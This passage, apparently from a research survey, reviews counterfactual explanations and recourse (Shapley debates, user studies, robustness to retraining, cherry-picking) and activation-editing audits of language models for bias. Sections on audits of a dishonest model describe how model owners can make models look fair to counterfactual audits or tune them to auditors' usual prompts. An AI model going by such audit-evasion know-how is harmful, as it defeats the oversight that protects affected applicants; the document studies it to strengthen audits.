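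With correlations kept, either feature reveals the other, so they share the credit equally whichever one the model uses.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, see this as a strength. Anyone can rewrite a model by adding a quantity that is zero for all real cases. Here, savings minus a quarter of income is zero for every customer, and adding four times this quantity to the original score gives six times savings. Every customer's score stays the same, but an explanation method that breaks the correlations no longer gives income any credit. If the feature were sex instead of income, a company could use this rewrite to make a discriminatory model look fair.

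They showed this with a network that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. They trained it further, penalizing changes in its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. The Shapley value for sex fell to zero when correlations were broken, but the two networks' explanations remained similar when correlations were kept.

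Frye and colleagues also argue that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is uncontrolled, because nothing in training constrained it. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features that normally moved together, but in 1% of cases the first five features took the opposite value. A model detected these outliers perfectly, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest Shapley values. When the Shapley calculation broke the correlations between features, it mixed values from different cases and created new outliers. A quarter of the resulting explanations were wrong when the data contained very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The error rate was far lower when the calculation kept the correlations.

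Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the opposite choice. SHAP, a widely used software package, had aimed for the second formula and used the first as a convenient approximation. They argue that the first is the correct one, because explaining a model means finding what causes its output. Income and savings may affect each other in the applicant's life, but the bank's software computes its output from a separate entry for each, and someone can change one entry without changing the other. To find the effect of one entry, an experimenter sets it and lets the others vary as they usually do. Conditioning on it instead would mix its effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. Setting an entry also doesn't require knowing how features affect each other outside the computer, which recourse researchers rarely know.

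Their simplest example has two features, each 0 or 1 and always equal, and a model that returns the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. A method that preserves the correlation between the features gives the second feature half the credit for this difference, even though the model never uses it, while a method that breaks the correlation gives it none.

Each side based its experiments on its own definition of a correct answer. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which is exactly the feature's Shapley value in a linear model when correlations between features are broken. Frye and colleagues defined the right explanation of an outlier as the set of features that broke the usual pattern in the data.

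Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between Shapley values that break correlations among features and ones that keep them depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from values that broke correlations. They then simulated patients' responses to a drug as a function of 40 genes out of 1,000. They found more of the 40 with values that kept correlations, because a sparse model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest.

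The loan test changed features separately, as though raising someone's income could never raise their savings. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option that counts such indirect effects, but it requires causal knowledge that Janzing and colleagues did not need.

In the census example, the zero for sex correctly shows that changing that entry would not change the prediction, but it would mislead anyone who read it as evidence that the network treats men and women alike. Recourse methods also reflect one side or the other of this dispute. StEP, the method of Hamer and colleagues, does not use the model's behaviour away from the training points, so it would give the same directions for the bank's two models.

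### The Alien Zoo experiment

A counterfactual that misdescribes a model might still help people, and an accurate one might not. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would perform better with these explanations because they would learn when to trust the system, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how it reached its answers. User studies can therefore show that explanations are useful without showing whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausible" to mean convincing to people, not close to real data.

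In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether people learn more from counterfactuals restricted to real cases. They used a game they had introduced in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), in which the player is a zookeeper who must work out what to feed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, the player chooses up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, the game shows the player's last two choices alongside choices that would have led to better results. In the earlier study, players who received counterfactuals did better than players who received no explanation.

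Under the hidden rule, more leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. A decision tree trained on 10,922 examples predicted the growth. One group of players received the closest counterfactual, the smallest change that would have improved the prediction. The other group received counterfactuals chosen only from the training examples.

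Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 50 to each group. They excluded 26 for reasons fixed in advance, such as rushing or repeating the same unsuccessful choice, leaving 40 in the closest group and 34 in the training-data group. They expected the training-data group to learn more because its members repeatedly saw representative examples.

The closest group did better, but the difference was significant only in the last two rounds, with standardised differences of d = 0.69 in round 11 and d = 1.10 in round 12, which are conventionally medium to large. Averaged over the whole game, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). It changed over the rounds (p = 0.017), but this effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variance not due to other factors (partial η² = 0.029).

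Players rated the feedback's helpfulness at 3.70 on average in the closest group and 3.64 in the training-data group. The groups also gave similar ratings for how well they could use the feedback and how useful it would be to others, and they made decisions equally fast. The closest group was no better at identifying which plants mattered, and only the training-data group did significantly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. Players in the closest group may have found better diets without understanding the rule any better.

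Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual believable when it resembles what they actually did, and that large changes are harder to take in. A simpler possible explanation is that the closest counterfactual changes only what the model requires, while a training example is likely to differ in irrelevant plants too. If so, the players had the same problem as the loan applicant whose counterfactual included an unnecessary rise in income.

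The experiment is weak evidence against plausibility in general. The full data contained every combination of plants equally often, so no combination was unrealistic. The researchers used a sparse random sample of it for training so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Loan applicants know that some combinations of income and savings are odd, whereas the players had no prior knowledge of what aliens usually eat. The players were also novices who could choose any diet, and Kuhl and colleagues call for larger studies to confirm the result.

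### User studies since 2025

More recent studies have asked people to judge counterfactuals rather than learn from them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 12 counterfactuals each, drawn from a set of 85 about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, for qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction. They compared the ratings with seven computed measures, including a counterfactual's mean distance to the five nearest training cases. Correlations were generally weak and varied by dataset, and combining more measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

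With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. It also generated every counterfactual with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, so very unrealistic ones were probably rare. Still, the study should have detected a measure that closely tracked people's judgements.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people to choose between pairs of recommendations for invented loan applicants. In each pair, one recommendation was closer to the applicant's original data by ordinary distance, and the other was closer when the researchers weighted each change by their own guess of how hard it was. People chose the first in 64% of cases and the second in 36%. These figures do not apply to recommendations in general, because the researchers picked only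 pairs on which the two measures disagreed. One participant would rather have moved from a private to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

In a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues learned each person's weights and the largest change that person would accept for each feature. A model that combined the two predicted 84% of choices. This result supports asking applicants what they find difficult, but the study did not test closeness to real data, because the researchers had already removed recommendations they considered implausible.

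In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight qualities, including feasibility, trust and overall satisfaction. Liedeker and colleagues point out that such work relies on people's own ratings of each quality, so it cannot show whether a computed measure could replace them. None of these three studies repeated the Alien Zoo comparison with realistic data, so it is still unknown whether plausible counterfactuals help people learn in a familiar setting.

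### Which constraint for which use

For someone who only wants to understand a decision, the best counterfactual is usually a close one that changes few features, as long as it is not one of the model's isolated errors. Requiring it to resemble real cases can add changes that aren't needed to flip the model's decision. The Alien Zoo result weakly supports this.

Someone who wants a different decision next time needs actions they can achieve, judged by how hard that person finds them. An unusual result is no reason to rule an action out, as with the applicant who could double her savings. Faithfulness still matters because an applicant facing the savings-only model should not spend years trying to raise her income.

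A person contesting a decision may need a deliberately unrealistic counterfactual. If ethnicity is correlated with address and schooling, changing ethnicity alone produces an unusual profile, which a density threshold could reject. But if the decision stays the same, this rules out only direct use of the ethnicity entry. Someone who suspects the model discriminates through address needs an analysis that keeps the correlations, as in the census example.

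An auditor has reason to search for counterfactuals both with and without a plausibility constraint. Errors found only without the constraint probably affect few ordinary applicants, though someone could still exploit them. For models with gradients, ECCCo provides another check. If ECCCo's counterfactuals are much less realistic than those from a generator trained on the data, the auditor should not take the generator's realism as evidence that the model has learned anything realistic.

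## Instability, discretion and manipulation

Once a bank has chosen its constraints, many counterfactuals usually still satisfy them. The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 10 (both in thousands), could be approved by saving more, earning more or both. Even if she must fit the pattern of past customers, she can qualify with any income of 53.3 or more. The counterfactual she receives can depend on chance details of the search or of the model's training, and also on what the bank wants her to see.

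### Nearly identical applicants

Many counterfactual searches start at the person's own data and take small steps that lower the objective, stopping when no small step lowers it further. If the objective has a single valley, every search ends at the bottom of it. But a neural network's score can create several valleys, and two nearly identical people may start on opposite sides of a ridge, so one may get much harder advice than the other only because of where the search began. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that this problem affects the 2017 search, DiCE and the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise.

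A sudden change in advice isn't always a mistake. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 50 or savings of at least 20, and our applicant is 10 short of both thresholds. If she had slightly more income, her shortest route to approval would be to earn more, and if she had slightly more savings, it would be to save more. Either small difference would determine which advice she gets, but would hardly change how much more she needs to earn or save.

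The same limit holds for any model. If two people are a distance D apart and can make the same changes, the distances to their nearest counterfactuals differ by at most D, because either person could first change to match the other and then follow the other's advice. So if a search gives near-identical people counterfactuals at very different distances, it has missed a nearer one for at least one of them.

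### Equally accurate models

Models that are equally accurate can still disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank is choosing between its original rule, the savings-only model and a third rule that multiplies income by 1.5, each with a threshold of 80. Customers who save exactly a quarter of their income get the same score from all three, so their records give the bank no reason to prefer one. But the rules give different scores to most of the profiles that the applicant might be advised to reach:

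| Counterfactual | Income plus twice savings | Six times savings | 1.5 times income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44, savings 18 | 80 | 108 | 66 |
| Income 60, savings 10 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Income 40, savings 20 | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Income 53.3, savings 13.3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Only the last profile passes under every rule, because it fits the pattern of past customers, where the rules have to agree. The data don't determine how the rules should treat other combinations.

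Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested whether such data-supported counterfactuals remain valid under a different model more often than those that simply minimise the change to the input, which they call sparse. They generated counterfactuals for one model on the Give Me Some Credit and HELOC data, then counted how many were still valid under other models with similar error rates. Their VAE-based method did better than Growing Spheres and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues in every comparison except the move from a random forest to a linear model on HELOC, where it did slightly worse.

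The data-supported counterfactuals also required larger changes on both datasets. One refused 36-year-old had been 30 to 59 days late with three payments and more than 90 days late with four. Growing Spheres changed very little, but it recommended an impossible −0.13 real estate loans. The VAE-based method set every count of late payments to zero. Most credit models would probably give a good score to someone who always pays on time, but this applicant can't undo past late payments.

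### When the data change

Banks also retrain their models on new data. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model, generated advice from it, trained the same kind of model on changed data and counted how much of the advice the new model rejected. They used bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and the German Credit data before and after corrections. These are some of the failure rates:

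| Change in data | Model | Method of Ustun and colleagues | 2017 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Logistic regression | 97% | 98% |
| | SVM | 3% | 100% |
| | XGBoost | 0% | 0.5% |
| Schools, Jordan to Kuwait | Logistic regression | 77% | 66% |
| | SVM | 90% | 100% |
| | XGBoost | no advice found | 57% |
| German Credit, corrected | Logistic regression | 8% | 4% |
| | SVM | 100% | 0% |
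| | XGBoost | 8% | 24% |

No method or type of model was reliably safe. Advice could also fail without a drop in accuracy. Logistic regression on the bail data became slightly more accurate (from 94% to 95.4%), but nearly all of its earlier advice failed. Causal recourse, which could be tested only on the credit data, failed for no one with logistic regression but for 96% of people with a random forest. The school test is the least realistic, since a school would be unlikely to replace a model of its own students with one trained in another country. It was also small, with 129 students from Jordan and 122 from Kuwait.

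Cheap advice is especially fragile because it stops close to the decision boundary. Rawal and colleagues prove that, if changes in the model average out to zero, the closer of two counterfactuals is at least as likely to fail as the farther one. They also derive a failure rate for linear models. Suppose that counterfactuals overshoot the boundary by varying amounts, which follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ, and that the new boundary is stricter by δ. The share that fails is then

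1 − e^(−ρδ).

If the boundary moves by 0.5, 39% of the advice fails when the average overshoot is 1, and 10% fails when it is 5.

Rawal and colleagues also conclude that data-supported advice is less predictable than sparse advice and potentially riskier, which seems to contradict the earlier study. But their example of a data-supported method comes from Ustun and colleagues, and Pawelczyk and colleagues had classed that method as sparse. The method limits each feature to values found in the data but does not check whether the combination of values is realistic, so the result is weak evidence against methods that do check this.

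The two studies also examined different kinds of change. Staying near real cases helps when models trained on the same data disagree about unusual profiles, but not when the bank becomes stricter with everyone. With a threshold of 82, the original rule would reject all four profiles in the loan table, including the plausible one.

### Validity under every nearly optimal model

One remedy is to build a safety margin into the advice. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which it describes as the first attempt to generate recourse that withstands changes in the model. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for counterfactuals that are valid under all nearly optimal models. Write θ for a model's parameters, L(θ) for its training loss and θ̂ for the parameters with the lowest loss. The set of nearly optimal models, known as the Rashomon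 set, is

R(ε) = {θ : L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε},

where ε is the amount by which a model's loss may exceed the minimum.

If this set contains all three of the bank's rules, the applicant needs savings of at least 13.3 to satisfy one rule and an income of at least 53.3 to satisfy another. A profile that meets both conditions also passes the original rule. The nearest such profile is therefore the plausible one, and the search finds it without modeling the data's density. Reaching that profile requires a larger change than satisfying the original rule alone.

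The full set is too large to check model by model, so ElliCE approximates it with an ellipsoid around θ̂. The shape comes from H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as the parameters move. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ is

θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′),

and this must reach the threshold. The subtracted term is large for combinations of features that the training data hardly cover, because nearly optimal models can disagree about them.

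Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a larger ε always means a larger distance. They also compared ElliCE with other methods, using neural networks and data on diabetes. A counterfactual passed only if it stayed valid under every model in a test collection. They built one collection by retraining with different random seeds, and another by making small adversarial changes to a trained network's weights. T:Rex, one of the other methods, searches for counterfactuals around which the network's predictions are stable.

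| Method | Passed after retraining | Distance | Passed after adversarial changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
| T:Rex | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 |
| ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |
| PROPLACE | 48% | 2.01 | 8% | 2.01 |

Much of the advice that stayed closest to the person's original data failed the harder test. Every method scored well on plausibility, with local outlier factors close to 1, so this measure could not separate advice that passed from advice that failed.

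ElliCE's advantage depends on the data. On German Credit, ElliCE passed every time, but its two competitors passed at least 97% of the time at similar distances. Turbal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the ellipsoid, not the true set, and that for neural networks it reflects only local variation. In these networks, ElliCE varies only the last layer.

### Advice that fails because people follow it

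Recourse can itself cause the change in the data. If many refused applicants briefly borrow money to raise their bank balances, balances will predict repayment less well, and the next model will give them less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls advice performatively valid if those who follow it and satisfy the original model also satisfy the best model retrained on data that include them, whatever their share of the new data.

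They identify two possible reasons for failure when there are no hidden common causes. The first is that the advice changes an effect of the outcome, as in the borrowing example. The second is that the decision or the advice depends on such an effect, which can be a problem even when the advice brings real improvement. In their invented example, half of all job applicants have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but applicants without one are active only if they are qualified. The company refuses people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified.

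Suppose they all get degrees and become active on GitHub as a result. About 18% of them are now qualified, so the degree has helped some of them. But the new graduates look exactly like the earlier ones, of whom 55% were qualified. If the new graduates supply 20% of the training data, the share of people with this profile who are qualified drops to 43%. A company that requires at least 50% would then refuse everyone with a degree.

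The only general remedy is for the decision model to ignore features that are effects of the outcome, which may make it less accurate. Under some common assumptions, such as linear relationships with additive noise, advice that changes only causes is enough. König and colleagues tested this in five artificial settings and one based on real data about college grades. A third of the data for the retrained model came from people who had followed the advice. In the grades setting, acceptance of these people dropped by nearly 80% if their advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or from causal recourse aimed at acceptance. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance did not change in any setting. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, which made gaming attractive, so the size of the drop is not an estimate of what usually happens.

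The law could instead make the lender bear the risk. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) report in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would then get the loan even if the bank had since replaced its model. This protects someone who spends two years saving, but it also obliges the bank to lend to people who only gamed the score.

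### Who decides what the applicant learns

A counterfactual is useful partly because it leaves out most features. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives the lender a new kind of power, because someone has to choose which features to leave out, and that choice cannot be purely technical.

The distance measure can affect which change a lender recommends. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while another's might make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify either by earning $8,000 more or by staying in her job for another year. The first lender would count the raise as 1.6 years and tell her to wait, while the second would count it as 0.8 years and tell her to earn more. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for her to get a raise.

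The lender also chooses which outcome to explain. The changes an applicant needs to make may depend on the interest rate of the loan, so a lender could explain only how to get the loan that brings it the most profit. The applicant might not know that a lower rate was available. Incomplete advice can also hurt her. If she is told to earn more but not that long employment counts in her favor, she may change jobs for a higher salary and be refused again.

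Legal rules on explanations leave similar choices open. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. One officially suggested method is to find the factors on which the applicant's score is furthest below the average for all applicants. If the average applicant has an income of 52 and savings of 13, our applicant scores 12 points below average on income and 6 below on savings, so the bank would list income first. But in the counterfactual with the smallest total change, she increases her savings.

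Even a well-intentioned lender would not know what the applicant can manage. It could find out by collecting data about her health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade her privacy in the name of her autonomy.

### Diverse sets and disclosure

One reply is to show several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. Wachter and colleagues already thought that a diverse set would often be more informative than the single closest one. Other researchers have proposed interactive tools that let people try out changes. Barocas and colleagues consider such approaches perhaps the most promising, but they doubt that firms will adopt them extensively, because people could reconstruct the model from enough answers. In the loan example, anyone who knows that the rule is linear can find the whole decision boundary by drawing a line through two of the counterfactuals,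 (44, 18) and (60, 10).

Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders disclose, at a minimum, how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring fiduciary duties, which would require lenders to explain their decisions in the way that best serves the applicant, much as a lawyer must act in a client's interests.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, examined how much disclosure would achieve. They start from the set of explanations that a provider could have given for a case x,

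E(x) = {A_f(x) : f ∈ F, A ∈ M},

where F contains the models considered, M contains the explanation methods and A_f(x) is the explanation that method A produces for model f. A utility function ranks the members of this set, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not at the top of the ranking. In one example, a lender professes to prefer explanations that change few features. He tells a woman to earn up to 10,000 more and work for two more years, although being male would have been enough to change the decision.

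Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status in the Adult data. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, an auditor with access to the full procedure could detect this selection within ten cases. When the provider claimed to rank them by the number of changed features, many explanations tied, so the first ten cases looked consistent with the claim. Eight of the first 100 cases exposed the selection.

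Chance variation makes detection even harder. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs with different random seeds. Each pair had one unrestricted run and one that could not change sensitive features, and every run covered the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features per person on average than the unrestricted run. An auditor therefore needs to know how much explanations vary by chance before interpreting a difference between them. By inference, a test of a steering vector needs comparison directions for the same reason.

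A single better explanation proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out can require checking every possible explanation. A provider can also examine the candidates first and then announce a reasonable ranking that favours the one it prefers. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more trust in standard, reproducible procedures than in trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. Their definition assumes that the procedure does not depend on the results, which suggests that providers should register the model, method and ranking before they generate any explanations. If an auditor can query the model directly, the provider no longer controls which counterfactuals the auditor sees.

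### Audits of a dishonest model

Direct queries can miss manipulation if the model's owner has prepared for them. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a model can appear fair in a counterfactual audit while treating groups unequally, and that checking the counterfactuals for outliers did not expose such a model.

The plausibility of a counterfactual is therefore no evidence that it is an honest explanation. It can resemble real cases even if the search missed an easier set of changes for the person who received it, or if someone in another group would get an easier set.

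An auditor can make an audit harder to deceive by varying where the search starts. Of the alternatives Slack and colleagues tried, adding random noise to the starting point protected best. They did not test searching from several starting points and keeping the closest valid result, but this can only bring the auditor nearer to the true minimum distance. The auditor can also compare near-identical people, whose true minimum distances should be almost the same.

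Letting the search change fewer features also made models harder to manipulate, with little effect on their accuracy, though an auditor looking for discrimination should still let the search change race and sex. Smaller networks were harder to manipulate too, but in one test using a smaller network reduced accuracy from 80% to 72%.

Slack and colleagues also call for methods with optimality guarantees, although they did not test any. Integer programs, such as the one by Ustun and colleagues, offer these guarantees and do not depend on a starting point. The guarantee applies only to the stated model, distance and permitted changes, so an auditor should set the distance and permitted changes independently of the model's owner. Keeping the audit method secret could make the audit harder to prepare for, but Slack and colleagues note that public agencies often publish their tests so that firms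 know how to comply.

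## Editing activations to audit a language model

An auditor with access to a language model's activations can edit them instead of altering the model's inputs. For example, to test whether a model rates male and female loan applicants alike, the auditor can leave the applications unchanged and edit the activations that represent gender. A developer can train a model to do well on the prompts that auditors usually send, but preparing it for edited activations is probably harder. Edited activations may still mislead the auditor, as altered inputs may.

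### Why the lessons of recourse might apply

The argument for applying the lessons of recourse here is an inference with three premises:

1. In both practices, someone draws conclusions from a model's response to a constructed state.
2. Training constrains that response only near states that actually occur.
3. The conclusion is about the model's ordinary operation.

If all three are true, the model's response to a state unlike any that ordinarily occurs may be an accident of training, like the bank's approval of people with incomes between 45 and 47 and savings between 11 and 12. Such a response would be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

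Recourse and activation editing both depend on constructed states. *CausaLM* (2020), which presents a method for making a language model's representations ignore a chosen concept, states as its "fundamental premise" that comparing an original representation with the edited one is a good approximation to comparing a text with a properly altered text. The two practices differ greatly in how the change is made. An applicant has to earn the extra income herself, while an auditor makes the edit in software, so what recourse researchers learned about effort, waiting times and immutable features has no direct counterpart in activation editing.

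The premise about training is only roughly true. Training doesn't test how the later layers respond to activations that no text produces. But those layers don't respond arbitrarily, because the same weights process every activation and a small edit usually has a small effect. Auditors have to test, for each model and direction, how far they can edit an activation before the response stops being meaningful.

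Researchers also break correlations on purpose to find out which values a model uses, as Janzing and colleagues recommended for input features. For example, two numbers in an activation might always be equal on real text, and a later layer might add them. If a researcher raises only the first number by 1, the total rises by 1, which correctly shows that the layer uses that number. But a text that raises one number by 1 also raises the other, so the total rises by 2. The unnatural edit is therefore useful for learning how the computation works, but not for predicting the effect of a different text.

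Finally, some audits examine how a model behaves under tampering or attack. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can edit its activations, so a dangerous response to an edit matters even if those activations would never occur in ordinary operation. Edits can also help auditors estimate how a model might behave on the worst possible inputs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which tampering with activations or weights helped predict how vulnerable a model was to prompt attacks in the worst case.

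The argument is strongest for a claim such as "this model's credit ratings depend on gender", which most people would take to be about the applications the model receives.

### Matching the requirements

Most requirements for counterfactuals have a counterpart for edited activations:

| Notion | For an altered input | For an edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the desired output | The output changes in the way the researcher specified |
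| Proximity | The case changes little | The edit is small, for example relative to the usual length of the activation vector |
| Plausibility | The case fits the distribution of real cases | The activation fits the natural distribution and is not a divergent representation |
| Actionability | The person can bring the change about | Some input yields the edited state |
| Faithfulness | The explanation reflects what the model has learned and does | The response reflects computations that the model also uses without the edit |
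| Adversarial example | The model errs although the correct answer has not changed | The output changes although the named concept plays no part in the change |

Actionability is the loosest match, because the question changes from whether a person can make a change to whether any input can produce the edited state. This still matters because, if no input can, users will never see the model's response to that state unless someone edits the activations again.

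Editing activations also partly resembles causal recourse, where raising the loan applicant's income may also raise her savings. When a researcher edits an activation, the later layers recompute their values, but the other activations in the same layer keep the values computed from the original text.

### Whether any input yields the edited state

In the earlier example, adding a steering vector changed the activation (2, −1) to (2, 2). This state is realisable if some prompt would have produced it without the edit. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so almost no edited vector will exactly match a real one, and a useful test has to allow some tolerance. The later layers also use the activations at every position in the text, so a state is realisable only if a single prompt produces all of them together, which is a stricter condition than finding a separate prompt for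 each.

A direct approach is to turn the edited representation back into text. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, did this with short biographies from the internet. Write enc for the encoder that turns a text s into a vector, and f for the edit. They look for the text

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s))).

Researchers have no exact inverse of the encoder, so they train language models to approximate it. One model generates a text that might have produced the edited vector. A second model receives this text, its encoding and the difference between that encoding and the edited vector, and writes a better text. The second step repeats until the encoding is close enough to the edited vector or the process reaches its computing limit.

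They tried three ways of editing the gender information in the vectors. LEACE erases linear information about gender. MiMiC shifts the vectors of one gender to match the mean and covariance of the other's, and MiMiC+ pushes them further in the same direction. When MiMiC changed women's biographies to men's, human readers took 82% of the results to be about men, compared with 3% of the originals. In the other direction, the share that readers took to be about women rose from 10% to 86%.

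The recovered texts also differed from the originals in more than gender. In one example, the original biography of a Florida lawyer called Barry Wax mentions no field of law. After MiMiC, "Ms. Wax" practises in several fields, including family law, and after MiMiC+ "Ms. Barry" works in family law and child custody. Biographies of male doctors often lost the title "Dr." and gained "Ms". When LEACE was used to erase gender, readers took 66% of the biographies of women to be about men, up from 11%, so the resulting texts were not neutral either.

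Some of these changes come from the inversion. Even without an edit, inversion sometimes altered numbers and places, and the reconstructed biographies were more predictable than the originals. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared word frequencies after each edit with those after inversion alone, but they acknowledge they could not fully separate the two effects.

A fluent biography doesn't prove that the edited state is realisable, because the inversion models return some text for any vector, much as REVISE's decoder returns a realistic customer for any latent number. To test realisability, one would have to encode the new text, measure its distance from the edited vector, and compare that with how far an unedited vector moves in the same process. Finding a matching prompt is also harder for a chat model, because an edit affects activations at many positions, whereas Avitan and colleagues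 worked with a single vector averaged over a whole text.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, answer a different question: what would a given text have been if the edited model had written it? A language model picks each word partly by chance, so running the edited model again would mix the effect of the edit with new random choices. To avoid this, they describe the choice as a contest. Each possible next word w has a score from the model and a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and the word with the highest sum wins:

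next word = the w with the largest score(w) + noise(w).

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "Paris" and 1.0 for "Rome", and the noise adds 0.3 and 0.5. The model writes "Paris" because its total is higher, at 2.3 against 1.5. If an edit changes the scores to 1.2 and 1.6, the same noise gives totals of 1.5 and 2.1, so the edited model would have written "Rome". The noise behind an existing text is unknown, so the method samples noise values that would have made the original model produce that text.

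Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects on 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences, most of which had nothing to do with the edits. They tested steering vectors for honesty and gender, ordinary instruction training, and MEMIT, which changes a model's weights to replace a single fact. MEMIT was the most precise, but it still changed the unrelated texts by about 10–15%, partly because one different word alters everything the model writes after it. In another edit, MEMIT changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. On sentences about the Louvre, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. One counterfactual also changed its founding from 1308 to 1108 and its founder to a pope.

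These counterfactuals help judge how precise an edit is, but they don't show whether the edited state is realisable, because the edit stays in place and no input has to reproduce it. They also depend on the assumed form of the noise. Other ways of making the random choice leave every word's probability unchanged but produce different counterfactuals, and no experiment on the model's outputs can show which is correct. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues found the same problem in recourse, where two causal models could fit all possible data and still give different counterfactuals for the same applicant.

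### An audit of bias with steering vectors

Cyberey and colleagues turned activation editing into a complete audit procedure. The auditor first decides what the model is for and which requirement it should meet, for example that its credit ratings should not depend on gender. The auditor then steers the model from one end of the concept, in this case gender, to the other and estimates how much the output changes.

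To find a direction for gender, they gave each model sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. For each sentence, they computed a disparity score, the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to the two genders. They measured each sentence's activation relative to the average for neutral sentences and weighted it by the sentence's score, so sentences that the model associated strongly with one gender counted most. This gave one candidate direction per layer, and they used separate validation sentences to choose the layer. For race, they used sentences in two dialects of American English, African American Language and White Mainstream English.

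During the audit, the prompt leaves out any explicit mention of gender or race, or marks it as unknown. Write h for the activation at the chosen layer, h₀ for the neutral average and v̂ for the direction with length 1. The edit is

h′ = h − ρ · v̂ + λ · k · v̂, with ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂.

Subtracting ρ · v̂ removes the activation's component along the direction, so every input starts from the same neutral point. The auditor then varies λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The factor k sets the strength of the edit and equals the range of the validation activations along the direction divided by the range of the model's disparity scores. To limit the influence of extreme sentences, both ranges run from the 10th percentile of the sentences leaning one way to the 90th percentile of those leaning the other.

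Suppose that v̂ is (0, 1), that neutral sentences average 0 on the second number, and that the prompt's activation is (2, −1). Removing the existing component leaves (2, 0). If the validation activations span 4.5 along the direction and the scores span 1.5, then k = 4.5/1.5 = 3, and the audit moves the activation from (2, −3) to (2, 3).

The last step fits a straight line to the outputs, and its slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept. If the average probability of a "bad" credit rating is 45% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the sensitivity is −5 percentage points. The model passes if the size of the slope is below the auditor's threshold.

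### Four decision tasks

In the credit task, a model rated 1,000 applicants using text descriptions made from a corrected version of the German credit data. In the judicial task, it decided whether to convict a defendant, or whether to sentence the defendant to life or death, when the only evidence was something the defendant had said in one of the two dialects. The other tasks were university admissions and multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

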